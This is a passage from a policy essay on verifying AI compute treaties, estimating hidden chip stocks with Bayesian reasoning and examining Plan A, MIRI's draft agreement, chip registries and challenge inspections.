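Koopmanschap and Barten say that combining independent methods raises the chance of detection, but in their own analysis, satellite and power monitoring both become less effective as sites shrink. Chip accounting and imagery make a better pair because their errors are unrelated. Chip accounting can be off because of a wrong guess about a factory's yield, while imagery can miss a disguised building.

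Baker and colleagues also make a good case that layers can reinforce each other. Hiding a data center from satellites may require specialist contractors and more accomplices, any of whom could talk. Suppose concealment cuts the chance that imagery finds the site from 0.6 to 0.2 but raises the chance that human sources reveal it from 0.5 to 0.7. The chance that all three methods miss the site is then 0.12, slightly above the original 0.1. Without the extra accomplices it would be 0.2. Whether concealment helps a state therefore depends on how many people it takes, and there is no public estimate of that number.

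Redundancy also has to cover every route to a violation. Baker and colleagues treat a system's overall chance of detection as roughly that of its weakest part, because a state will choose the route where detection is least likely. By this reasoning, a system that catches 90 percent of hidden sites but only half of the unreported work on declared chips has about a 50 percent chance of detecting a violation. A state could also split a violation between hidden sites and declared chips, keeping each part too small to notice.

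Repeated measurements by one method can share the same weaknesses, so they may add less evidence than a second method would. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests whether a verifier can recognize a training run in five-minute stretches of power readings. The study doesn't treat the 288 stretches in a day as independent draws, because the run's rhythm and the background noise stay the same all day. If the stretches were independent and each had a 5 percent chance of revealing the run, detection within a day would be almost certain. Similarly, if analysts can't recognize a disguised building in the first twenty satellite images, the next twenty may add very little.

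### From a yes or no to a range

Asking only whether a hidden site exists is too narrow, because a state might hide 20,000 H100e or 500,000, and finding no sign of hidden computing capacity is stronger evidence against the larger amount. The table extends the illustrative example to several amounts and includes the chance of shared deception.

| Hidden amount (H100e) | Prior | Chance that all methods miss it | Posterior |
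|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 | 66% |
| 20,000 | 20% | 0.9 | 24% |
| 200,000 | 20% | 0.28 | 7% |
| 500,000 | 10% | 0.22 | 3% |

To get the posterior, the analyst multiplies the prior for each amount by the chance of finding nothing if the state were hiding that amount, then divides by the sum of these products, 0.758. The chance that the state is hiding at least 200,000 H100e falls from 30 to 10 percent. But the chance that it is hiding 20,000 rises from 20 to 24 percent, because the search would probably have missed so few, and finding nothing makes the larger amounts less likely.

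An analyst could report this as a 34 percent chance that the state is hiding something, a 10 percent chance of at least 200,000 H100e and a 3 percent chance of 500,000. The average, 34,000 H100e, would be a poor summary because the most likely amount is zero and the main danger comes from large amounts, which are unlikely. A government deciding whether to stay in a treaty needs to know the chance that the hidden amount exceeds the level it considers dangerous.

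Published estimates already use ranges. CNAS (2025) estimates that smuggled chips made up 1 to 40 percent of the computing capacity China acquired in 2024 for training AI models, with a median of 10 percent. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that China could secretly acquire 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute before a deal. The group says in *Additional research for Plan A* that many of its members had different intuitions about covert projects. Such disagreement is worth reporting alongside a range, because one blended distribution can hide a split between people who expect very little and people who expect a lot.

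Estimates also go out of date. Zlotnick observed that evidence of a government's policy in January is weaker evidence of its policy in February, because governments change their minds. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that an honest state builds a hidden site, the posterior of 2.4 percent rises to 7.3 percent after a year without any searching, so keeping it at 2.4 percent requires new searches that find nothing.

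### Words for probabilities

Readers often get estimates in words, such as "likely", rather than numbers. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015) defines these words for US intelligence agencies.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

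In the single-site example, an analyst who assumed independence would report "almost no chance" that the site exists, while one who allowed for shared deception would call its existence "very unlikely". These terms are also coarse. "Likely" covers odds from about 1.2 to 1 up to 4 to 1, so a government weighing a response should ask for the numerical estimate as well.

Probability describes how likely an event is, while confidence describes the quality of the sources and reasoning behind that judgment. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A report on the example might say: "It is very unlikely that the state has a hidden site of this size. We have low confidence in this judgment because nobody has tested how often imagery finds such sites." US officials made the same distinction in their 2008 judgment about the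 purpose of Syria's reactor.

These rules grew out of the failure of the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq, which the National Intelligence University lists among those that used confidence language without explaining it. In 2004 Congress required reviews of whether intelligence reports express uncertainty properly, and ODNI issued the first version of its standards in 2007.

Intelligence agencies had tried numbers much earlier. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) describes a 1976 trial at the Defense Intelligence Agency, whose director wondered why analysts couldn't give percentages as weather forecasters do. Analysts added a percentage to each judgment and a letter from A to C for their confidence in the sources. The agency surveyed 750 readers, and most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages but had little enthusiasm for the letters. The agency then kept only the percentages.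 Losing the letters matters for a subject like hidden compute, where an estimate of 6.5 percent from tested methods calls for a different decision than the same estimate from guesswork.

### Three recurring errors and how to catch them

The CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) has one chapter on the errors analysts make in judging evidence and another on the errors they make in estimating probabilities. Three errors matter especially for hidden compute.

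**Assuming the adversary behaves like oneself.** In 1962 Cuban refugees reported seeing objects that looked like medium-range missiles. Zlotnick suggests that analysts doubted them partly because sending missiles to Cuba seemed too foolish for Moscow. An analyst today might assume that a covert project would use one large, efficient site, as an American company would. If the state accepted lower efficiency and spread the chips over twenty sites, the chance of finding the project in imagery might be 0.1 instead of 0.6. The posterior probability that the project exists would then be 5.3 percent in the independent case, not 2.4 percent.

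Analysts can check their reasoning by supposing that each hypothesis is true in turn and writing down what they would expect to see, including under a plan that seems wasteful or reckless. ODNI requires analysts to consider alternative hypotheses, state the assumptions their argument depends on and explain how their judgment would change if those assumptions were wrong. It also helps if one person rates a source's reliability before another reads what the source reported. Otherwise, a surprising report can make its source seem unreliable.

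Treating repeated reports as independent can make an estimate too confident. Suppose three reports of a hidden site each have a likelihood ratio of 3. If they are independent, they raise a prior of 20 percent to 87 percent, or "very likely". If all three come from the same person, they raise it only to 43 percent, or "unlikely". The estimates of chip smuggling are not fully independent either, since ChinaTalk and Epoch AI both built on the CNAS figures.

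Analysts can catch the error by tracing every report back to its origin and counting origins instead of reports. ODNI's *ICD 206*, a directive on sourcing, requires a citation wherever a judgment depends on a source. *Show Your Work*, by pangearesearch, quotes the directive's rule that analysts should cite "the most original source" available in a usable form. Tracing doesn't work if two agencies hide the identity of the same informant from each other, which is one argument for IFP's proposal to give analysts who study Chinese technology access to all the raw intelligence.

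**Letting policy set the conclusion.** Leaders who negotiated a treaty may want to hear that the other side is complying, and opponents of the treaty may want to hear the opposite. It is hard to judge from outside whether such preferences have shaped an estimate. For example, when official estimates of Huawei's output conflicted, the low figure suited the case for export controls and the high one suited the case for relaxing them, but that doesn't prove that policy produced either one.

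To check for political pressure, a reviewer can compare the change in the estimate with the change in the evidence. ODNI requires analysts to explain how a major judgment differs from earlier ones, and a House committee sought essentially the same explanation when it asked for the analysis behind the higher Huawei figure. If analysts record their prior and likelihood ratios before leaders choose a policy, a reviewer can see which number changed and ask why. ODNI also has an ombuds, an independent official who hears complaints about political pressure. Analysts at other agencies must normally raise a concern within their own agency first, but they can go straight to the ombuds if they believe those procedures won't keep the concern confidential.

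## How much hidden compute a treaty could tolerate

No search can rule out hidden chips completely, so governments negotiating an AI treaty would have to decide how much hidden compute they could accept. A reasonable test is whether the other governments could discover a hidden project and respond before it gave the cheating state a dangerous lead. The answer depends on how many chips are hidden and on what the treaty lets everyone else do with theirs.

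### Plan A's 98.5 percent

The best-known published figure is the AI Futures Project's estimate that the United States and China could locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. It comes from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the group released in July 2026, in which the two countries agree in 2029 to slow AI development and inspect each other's data centers. The blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, reports the estimate in *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

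Most of these chips are in huge data centers that are hard to hide, and inspectors would trace the rest through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) describes a process in which companies that bought more than 10,000 H100e declare their chips first. Within a year, the accounts cover every company that holds more than 0.001 percent of the world's compute, or about 2,800 H100e. About 1 percent of sales remain untraced, mostly because smugglers kept no customer records or owners retired the chips. Inspectors later find half of these chips with the help of satellite images, and both governments offer money and amnesty to anyone who reports the others.

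The published percentages describe different things. The table converts them to chips using the 200 million H100e that the AI Futures Project assumes the world will have at the start of 2029.

| Figure | Share | H100e, if the share is of the world's stock |
|---|---|---|
| Chips not located, according to Alexander | 1.5% | 3 million |
| Most that either side could be hiding after a year of declarations | About 1% | 2 million |
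| Sales still untraced after the satellite search | 0.5% | 1 million |
| What China could secretly acquire before a deal (80 percent range) | 0.1–1.4% | 200,000–2.8 million |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |

A stock of 200 million is plausible. Reaching it from Epoch AI's January 2026 count of 15 million would require growth of about 2.4-fold a year, slower than the tripling Epoch AI estimated for 2025.

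The scenario's covert project has only a sixth of the chips that 1.5 percent of the world's stock would provide. The two figures are consistent if the 1.5 percent refers to China's own stock, which would then be about 33 million H100e, or 17 percent of the world's. China's share at the start of 2026 was a little lower, about 13 percent if it had 2 million H100e. This reading is an inference, because Alexander applies the 98.5 percent first to all existing chips and then to China's, and doesn't give a number of chips.

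Alexander may instead have rounded the top of the group's range, 1.4 percent of the world's compute. In that case, the scenario's covert project is fairly small. The group's median estimate of what China could secretly acquire was about 1.5 million H100e, before accounting for the chance of detection.

Locating 98.5 percent would be far more than outsiders can do now. Suppose inspectors wanted a 95 percent chance of noticing that 500,000 H100e were missing from a stock of 33 million, with no more than one false accusation in twenty. By the chip balance arithmetic used earlier, they would have to know the expected stock to within about 0.8 percent. The 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled into China by the end of 2025 would be enough for the scenario's covert project, although those chips have many owners and would be old by 2029. Plan A's inspectors would have sales records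 and access to data centers, which outsiders lack, but nobody has tested how well such a system would work.

### Why the authors expect a hidden project to be slow

According to Alexander, the group calculated that the hidden 1.5 percent would take more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly building better AI systems) and a decisive advantage over other countries.

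The calculation assumes that AI progress depends heavily on compute. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project compares the covert project's 500,000 H100e with the world's 200 million, about half of which is used for AI research and development. All the open projects together would have about 200 times as much compute for research as the covert project. The AI Futures Project estimates that a leading developer before the deal would have had about 30 times as much.

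The paper also assumes that the hidden stock can't grow much once the deal begins, because auditors at the chip factories would check that all new chips went to monitored data centers. The covert project would have to manage with the chips it had diverted earlier.

Outside research would help a covert project, because Plan A requires AI developers to publish almost all their research. To limit this help, Plan A aims for most progress to come from larger computers rather than better algorithms, because a covert project can copy a published algorithm but not a data center. The treaty would also require monitoring of how customers use the best legal AI systems, which would make it hard for a covert project to have those systems do its research.

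In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that about 99 percent of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centers. He argues that if enough of this compute is inspected, a covert project using the rest couldn't keep up with the open ones. His group imagined such a project under a Chinese hydroelectric power station. Kokotajlo thinks the hidden compute could still become dangerous over decades.

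A reader of the scenario worked out that the covert project would match top human experts around 2043 and reach superintelligence around 2044. If the United States raced ahead without a deal, superintelligence would arrive in 2031, only a year after the agreement would have taken full effect. The reader asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do one year of work.

A simple formula shows what the group's answer requires:

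Years needed = (leading developer's chips ÷ hidden chips)^a

The formula assumes that the leading developer was one year from its goal when the pause began and that the covert project starts from the same point. The exponent *a* measures how strongly progress depends on compute. If it is 1, a project with a tenth of the chips takes ten times as long. If it is 0, the number of chips makes no difference. The group's own model is more detailed.

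| Exponent | 500,000 hidden H100e (30 times fewer) | 3 million hidden H100e (5 times fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 5 years |
| 0.75 | 13 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.5 | 5.5 years | 2.2 years |
| 0.25 | 2.3 years | 1.5 years |

If the exponent linking compute to progress is about 0.75, the project would take 13 years, from 2030 to 2043. With an exponent of 0.5, it would take less than half as long. If the hidden 1.5 percent were a share of the world's stock rather than China's, the project would take only about three years even with an exponent of 0.75. The estimate of "over a decade" therefore depends on both a small hidden stock and a strong link between compute and progress.

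A decade is also not a very long time to keep a weapons program secret. Of the five programs compared earlier, two stayed hidden for more than 15 years and three for less than ten. According to the scenario, other countries would probably detect a project of 500,000 H100e well before 2040. The scenario, quoted in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, gives the project less than a 10 percent chance of both staying hidden and progressing fast enough to win. It gives a much higher chance, around 50 percent, that the deal itself will break down or badly weaken by 2040.

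### Better algorithms, stolen models and other objections

Some readers expect algorithms to improve faster than Plan A assumes. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement thinks researchers will probably discover and publish a method efficient enough to build a superhuman AI on modest hardware. In the formula above, a tenfold gain in efficiency has the same effect as having ten times as many chips. It would shrink the covert project's disadvantage from 30-fold to threefold and, with an exponent of 0.75, cut the time needed from 13 years to a little over 2.

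The authors reply that Plan A would deliberately slow research on algorithms, and that sudden jumps of this kind have been rare. But slowing the research may be difficult. Another commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper on a training method that makes its models slightly smarter. By the time American officials have discussed it with Indian regulators, companies elsewhere have copied the method and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. This commenter doubts that regulation could slow progress by more than a factor of two. A podcast host in the same discussion says that Romeo Dean, one of the authors, accepted that the slowdown has to come from regulators and that making research public won't be enough.

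Keeping the research secret wouldn't solve the problem either. If American and Chinese officials oversaw each other's laboratories and someone there discovered a very efficient algorithm, both governments would know about it, and each could then run it on hidden chips. The paper adds that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe.

A state could also avoid much of the work by stealing a finished model. Plan A would slow data centers' outside connections so much that copying out a model would take decades, and would have guards search people for storage devices. But those measures wouldn't help with models that spies had already stolen. Kokotajlo assumes in the interview with 80,000 Hours that Chinese intelligence has deeply penetrated all the American AI companies.

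Even a small hidden stock could run many copies of a stolen model. If the model needs 400 billion operations to produce a token (a word or part of a word), an H100 running at 10 percent of its rated speed would produce about 250 tokens a second. At 50 tokens a second per copy, 500,000 H100e could run 2.5 million copies at once. These copies could write code and plan experiments, but the experiments would need chips too, so the project would still be short of compute.

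Kokotajlo argues more generally that anyone who thinks a hidden project could reach superintelligence in two years should expect the largest developers, with far more chips, to get there in a few months. That is a good argument that the world would be in even more danger without a treaty, but it doesn't show that the treaty would work, because the largest developers would be obeying its limits and the hidden project wouldn't. The developers' greater speed would help only if their governments learned about the project in time to lift the limits.

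The group also argues that a covert project with less than a 10 percent chance of winning wouldn't be worth attempting. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's blog objects that China might gain from the deal even if its hidden project failed, because the deal would slow down the United States. This is a convincing reason to doubt that China wouldn't try, but it doesn't make the project more likely to succeed, and China would still have to weigh the benefit against the risk of getting caught and losing the deal.

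### From hidden chips to training runs

Plan A compares a covert project with the progress of everyone else. Other proposals put a fixed limit on the size of training runs, and under such a treaty a much smaller number of hidden chips can matter. The conversion is:

FLOP = H100e × 989 trillion × utilization × seconds

Utilization is the share of their rated speed that chips reach in practice. At 40 percent utilization, one H100 performs about 3.4 × 10²¹ operations in 100 days.

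MIRI's 2025 draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Meta's paper on Llama 3.1, a language model released in July 2024, reports that training the largest version took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 38 times that limit. The table shows how quickly different hidden stocks could reach the limit.

| Hidden H100e | FLOP in 100 days | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 98 days |
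| 10,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁵ | 3 days |
| 100,000 | 3.4 × 10²⁶ | 7 hours |
| 500,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁷ | 84 minutes |
| 3 million | 1.0 × 10²⁸ | 14 minutes |

The larger figures assume that all the chips can work on one run without losing speed. A project that spread its chips over many sites would probably fall short of 40 percent utilization.

About 300 chips would therefore be enough to break the limit. They would cost $7.5 million at $25,000 each and need about 0.4 MW of IT power. If the state could wait a year, 80 chips would be enough. This is also why the draft agreement requires registration of even small clusters. A cluster of 16 H100e, the largest exempt from registration, would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, but 19 such clusters working together could do it in 100 days.

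AI has no agreed equivalent of the "significant quantity" that nuclear inspectors use for plutonium, but any limit on training runs implies one, which is the amount of hardware a violator would need to break the limit. Under MIRI's limit, a violator training for 100 days would need about 300 H100e, or 0.00015 percent of Plan A's world stock in 2029. If inspectors located 98.5 percent of that stock, the missing 3 million H100e would be about 10,000 times that amount.

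None of the search methods described earlier comes close to finding 300 chips reliably. The error in the example chip balance was 1,000 times larger, and any site below about 10,000 H100e is hard to find by satellite. Inspectors would need very complete sales records or a tip from an insider.

The same hidden stock can therefore be tolerable under one treaty and disastrous under another. Under Plan A, a secret site with 10,000 H100e would have 0.005 percent of the world's compute, and its owners would struggle to keep up with published research. In 100 days, the same site could train a model using 34 times the compute that MIRI's draft allows. If everyone else obeyed that limit, the cheating state could soon have the most advanced AI in the world.

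A training run could break the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP without creating a dangerous AI. Developers had already trained models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2024 without causing a disaster, so a run slightly above the limit might produce nothing new. The gap between the limit and the level of compute that is dangerous gives inspectors some room for error, but nobody knows how large that gap is, and it shrinks as algorithms improve.

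Negotiators could also set the limit based on what they can detect. Suppose sites below 10,000 H100e usually escape notice. A site just under that size could train a model with about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, so a treaty that relied on satellites alone could not reliably enforce a lower limit. If ten such sites worked together, the lowest enforceable limit would rise to 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about nine times the compute of Meta's 2024 run. A limit that high might defeat the purpose of a treaty meant to stop AI from becoming much more capable.

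### How the danger changes over time

A hidden stock shrinks every year as chips fail if the state can't buy replacements, but better algorithms let each remaining chip do more. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement guesses that software becomes 100 to 1,000 times more efficient per decade. The table uses the lower figure, about 1.6-fold a year, for a stock that starts at 500,000 H100e. It compares the 3 percent annual failure rate used earlier with a rate of 20 percent, which is closer to another commenter's belief that most chips break after about five years of use.

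| Years after the deal | Working chips, 3% failure (H100e) | Equivalent at the original efficiency | Working chips, 20% failure (H100e) | Equivalent at the original efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 5 | 429,000 | 4.3 million | 164,000 | 1.6 million |
| 10 | 369,000 | 37 million | 54,000 | 5.4 million |

Even at the higher failure rate, the project could do as much after ten years as 5.4 million H100e could have done at the start. Chip failures would cancel out the better algorithms only if 37 percent of the chips failed every year. The estimate assumes that the project learns of every improvement and that the treaty doesn't slow algorithmic research. If the treaty cut the algorithmic gain to tenfold per decade, the project would have the equivalent of 3.7 million H100e after ten years at the lower failure rate, and about 540,000 at the higher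 one.

The hidden stock's share of the world's compute could shrink very quickly. Plan A lets countries keep building monitored data centers, and according to Hamamoto, the world's compute in the scenario reaches 60 billion H100e in 2034. The 429,000 working hidden chips would then be about 0.0007 percent of the total, down from 0.25 percent in 2029. Published algorithms wouldn't help the covert project catch up, because everyone could use them.

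Whether this growth makes the world safer depends on what the hidden chips are for. A state trying to overtake everyone else would become less and less likely to succeed. A state that needed only a fixed level of ability, for example to design a biological weapon, would get closer to it every year, however many chips other countries had. Those countries might build better defenses with their larger stock.

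The readers and authors also disagreed about a treaty that would destroy chips and the factories that make them. The AI Futures Project argues that 100,000 hidden chips would give a state little advantage under Plan A but might give it a large one under a long shutdown. By 2040, the state's hidden project could have made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient while nobody else was allowed to train advanced models.

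The commenter who proposed the shutdown is less worried. They think governments willing to blow up their own chip factories would be too afraid of AI to cheat, and that espionage would have a more than 70 percent chance of exposing a covert project anyway. Even if the project succeeded, its owners would have to build robots, factories and weapons before they could use their AI to dominate other countries, and satellites could detect that construction. The commenter thinks Plan A is more vulnerable to a covert project, because a secret AI could help its owners seize part of the legal compute stock. One percent of that 60 billion H100e stock would be 600 million H100e, or 1,200 times the compute of the original covert project.

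Both sides make reasonable points, but the case for the shutdown relies more on guesses about how governments would behave. The 70 percent figure is one person's estimate, and the Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons program right after signing a treaty against such weapons. The inspectors' odds might still improve over time under a shutdown. Another commenter suggests that undeclared chips would become rarer as they wore out, owners sold them to buyback programs, new officials came forward and intelligence agencies gathered more evidence.

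### The 1963 test ban talks

Calculations can show what a hidden stock of compute could do, but governments still have to decide how much doubt they can accept. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union faced this problem when they began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1958. Each side could detect most tests in the atmosphere with its own instruments. Underground tests were harder to identify because their tremors could look like those of small earthquakes, so the Americans wanted inspectors to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors.

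Much of the argument was about the number of visits. The United States at one stage asked for 20 a year in the Soviet Union. In December 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, believing the Americans had indicated they would accept about that many. By February 1963 the United States had come down to seven, partly because its scientists had found that fewer Soviet earthquakes resembled explosions than they had thought. Neither side would go further. They also disagreed about how inspectors would choose the sites and how large an area they could search.

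An invented example shows how much the number of inspections mattered. Suppose there are 40 suspicious tremors in a year, four of them are secret tests, and inspectors choose sites at random. With three visits, they have a 28 percent chance of reaching at least one of the tests. With seven visits the chance is 55 percent, and with 20 it is 95 percent. Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious tremors first.

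Seismologists could better estimate the chance of detecting a secret nuclear test, but they couldn't say how high that chance needed to be. Soviet leaders saw every on-site inspection as an opportunity to spy. President Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, and many senators worried about Soviet cheating. The acceptable number of inspections also depended on how much the Soviet Union could gain from a few small secret tests, and American officials disagreed about that.

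Governments might find it even harder to agree on what counts as a serious violation of an AI treaty. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, while the evidence of a dangerous AI project might be the opinion of experts who often disagree. It also objects that Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes before the two countries resort to destroying each other's new data centers. Kokotajlo replied that countries would have to work out disputes case by case, but that this would still be better than the present situation.

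In 1963 the negotiators avoided the question of inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty, which banned tests only in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Both superpowers continued testing underground for more than 25 years. An AI treaty that followed this example would ban only training runs that need more chips than a state could hide. Smaller runs would remain legal, even if some governments considered them dangerous.

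## Treaty terms that make hidden compute easier to find

Negotiators could write treaty terms that make hidden chips easier to find, instead of banning only what satellites can already detect. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the MIRI draft that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, is a full treaty text with such terms. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues), a University of Oxford report, examines a wider range of agreements and how states could check compliance with them. The two works disagree on several points, although MIRI's Aaron Scher is an author of both.

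### The opening declaration

The draft gives each state 120 days to list every cluster above 16 H100e, including its location, the type and number of chips, and serial numbers where they exist. Inspectors would compare this register with several years of sales records from chipmakers such as Nvidia and Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programs got their chips through traceable channels at some point.

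Serial numbers would let inspectors pick individual chips from the sales records and ask to see them, which is much more precise than a chip balance. If a state had hidden 1.5 percent of the chips in the records, a random sample of 200 would include at least one hidden chip 95 percent of the time. But honest owners lose track of chips too. If another 1 percent were missing for innocent reasons, inspectors would have to distinguish a missing rate of 2.5 percent from the innocent rate of 1 percent, which takes a sample of about 850. Checking that many chips is still much easier than estimating a whole country's stock to within 1 percent.

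Sampling fails if the records are incomplete. A government that controls a chipmaker could delete sales before inspectors choose their sample, and smuggled chips appear in the records as sales to another country. Scher and colleagues suggest showing foreign inspectors only samples of the sales data to limit how much companies have to reveal, but this also makes deleted sales harder to notice.

An appendix to the draft sets earlier deadlines for larger clusters.

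| Cluster size (H100e) | Deadline for finding it | Time the cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Day 1 | 3 hours |
| 10,000 | Day 1 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | Day 10 | 12 days |
| 100 | Day 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | Year 2 | 2 years |

These times are shorter than those in the previous section because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50 percent utilization. For clusters of 100 to 10,000 H100e, the deadline falls just before a single cluster could reach the treaty's limit. But ten clusters of 100 H100e each, working together, would need only 12 days to reach it, and inspectors might not have found any of them by then. The appendix also allows two years to find the smallest clusters, although the treaty text requires states to register them within 120 days.

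A state that expects a treaty could set chips aside before signing. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that large secret government sites probably didn't exist yet, but that states might build them as they recognized AI's strategic importance. They want agencies to map foreign clusters before the treaty takes effect, and inspectors at major data centers on the first day to stop anyone from removing chips. These measures would do little about chips removed a year earlier. Long public negotiations therefore help a state that plans to cheat, unless agencies have already started counting chips.

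States could also stockpile parts. The draft's register covers finished chips in clusters and doesn't mention stored memory. Leftover memory like Huawei's can go into new chips, so a complete declaration would have to include memory stacks and unpackaged dies.

The draft does deal with exaggerated failure rates, by treating a broken chip as a working one until inspectors certify its destruction.

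### Factories and new sales

After the opening declaration, the draft would have inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared data center. They would monitor the production of logic dies and high-bandwidth memory, then testing, packaging and assembly. A factory would have to stop making AI chips if inspectors couldn't track its output.

Koopmanschap and Barten argue that monitoring every new chip would greatly simplify the search for hidden capacity. Only chips made before the treaty began could then be hidden, so the hidden stock couldn't grow, and a single search when a state joins would be enough. They consider such monitoring feasible because so few companies make the essential parts and machines. If it failed, governments could halt production altogether.

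The argument is sound if nothing leaks, but small leaks add up. If a country made 10 million H100e a year and 0.5 percent was diverted, it would have 250,000 undeclared H100e after five years. Searching "only once" could also take years, because any hidden site that inspectors miss at first would still be there. Koopmanschap and Barten don't examine how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Foreign inspectors would need access to SMIC's and CXMT's plants in China, and China would want the same access to American suppliers.

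The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles is a partial precedent. It let inspectors stay at the gates of former missile factories for up to 13 years and weigh, and in some cases X-ray, vehicles large enough to carry a missile. A car can carry hundreds of chips, so inspectors at a chip factory would also have to count products inside the plant. Harack and colleagues warn that chipmakers would strongly resist inspections that exposed their designs or manufacturing methods. Counting finished chips reveals much less than checking how they work, but it could still expose a factory's yield and customers.

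### Registries and location checks

A registry would record who owns each chip and perhaps where it is. Inspectors could identify a chip by a secret digital key stored inside it, though Harack and colleagues note serious doubts about how secure such keys are. They also mention a simpler method, sticking glitter to the chip and photographing it. The random pattern is very hard to copy, so a later photograph can show whether it is the same chip.

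Some chips could also help prove where they are. A trusted server sends a coded question that the chip can answer only with its key, then times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometers away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer without copying or moving the key.

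A chip that isn't connected to the network won't respond, but AI chips also fail often, so a missing response doesn't prove cheating. With 3 million chips and a failure rate of 3 percent a year, about 250 would stop responding every day. Inspectors would have to examine those chips or accept the owner's word that they had failed.

Scher and colleagues point out that existing chips would need a software update, which owners could refuse to install, and that a determined government could probably defeat the check anyway. They see the check mainly as a tool against smugglers and other private violators. Building new security features into the chips would take years because new chips would have to replace the old ones.

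US Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. As introduced, the bill gave the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location checks on advanced chips before export. These checks would help the US government trace Nvidia's chips, but not the ones Huawei makes in China.

### Challenge inspections

The draft lets any member request a challenge inspection based on "credible information". Once the treaty's Executive Council approves the request, the accused state has 24 hours to let inspectors in. Meanwhile, officials from another member can watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. No country would have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year.

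That limit matters if the evidence is weak. In the earlier example, a satellite search of China's large data centers flagged about 64 sites, of which at most one was secret. Visiting all of them would take more than three years, so inspectors would first need human sources or shipping records to shorten the list.

The approval rule is a bigger problem. The Executive Council begins with only two members, the United States and China, and must decide by consensus, so either could veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote to stop it. An AI treaty would need a similar rule for the threat of inspection to deter the two countries that own most of the chips.

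Even a strong right to inspect may go unused. In the first 25 years of the Chemical Weapons Convention, no state requested a challenge inspection. A failed request could embarrass the accuser, damage relations and provoke a demand in return.

### Building plans and whistleblowers

States could also agree to submit plans for new data centers before construction. Inspectors would compare the plans with satellite images and ask about unexplained rooms or extra cooling. Spare cooling equipment is common, so it would not be enough to justify an accusation.

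Iran's enrichment plant at Fordow shows why the reporting deadline matters. Iran claimed it didn't have to report the plant until 180 days before nuclear material arrived. The IAEA said Iran should have reported it as soon as it decided to build. Under the IAEA's rule, an unreported building is a violation even while it is empty, so inspectors don't have to wait for equipment to arrive or prove what it will do.

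The MIRI draft also bans deliberate concealment from satellites and other national technical means, as several nuclear treaties have done. Disguising a data center would therefore violate the treaty, even before anyone had counted its chips. The rule is hard to apply to a site in an ordinary-looking factory, because the owner can deny that the building was meant as a disguise.

The draft promises whistleblowers anonymous reporting channels, safe passage out of the country, and asylum for them and their families. It cancels confidentiality agreements that would stop them from reporting a violation, and makes retaliation a violation too. The United States made similar offers during and after the Cold War. A 1949 law allowed the CIA to bring in up to 100 defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union.

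The two works differ on how much this would help. Scher and colleagues think people working on a secret project may themselves fear superintelligence and want to report the project. Harack and colleagues see severe limits when the stakes are high, because a government can staff the project only with loyal people and keep inspectors away from anyone who saw a violation. Much depends on how many people know about the project, and asylum does little for people who can't leave the country.

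### How much evidence is enough

No published proposal gives a percentage at which suspicion justifies an inspection. In principle, a state should demand access when:

Probability of a hidden site > C ÷ (B + C)

B is the harm avoided by finding a real site, and C is the harm done by demanding access to an innocent one. If B is nine times C, the threshold is 10 percent. For a military attack, C is far larger. If wrongly bombing a site would do twice as much harm as leaving a real one alone, the threshold rises to 67 percent.

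Governments would disagree about B and C, as they did about the number of inspections in the test ban talks, but they should at least set different standards for different responses. The draft requires "credible" information or evidence in both cases, although military action must also be necessary, proportionate and normally a last resort.

A state could also begin by asking the suspected state for an explanation. Under the draft, the suspected state would have 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer. That may be too slow to stop a training run, since a site with 10,000 H100e could reach the treaty's limit in little more than a day. The request could still lead inspectors to the chips, which are harder to remove than the trained model.

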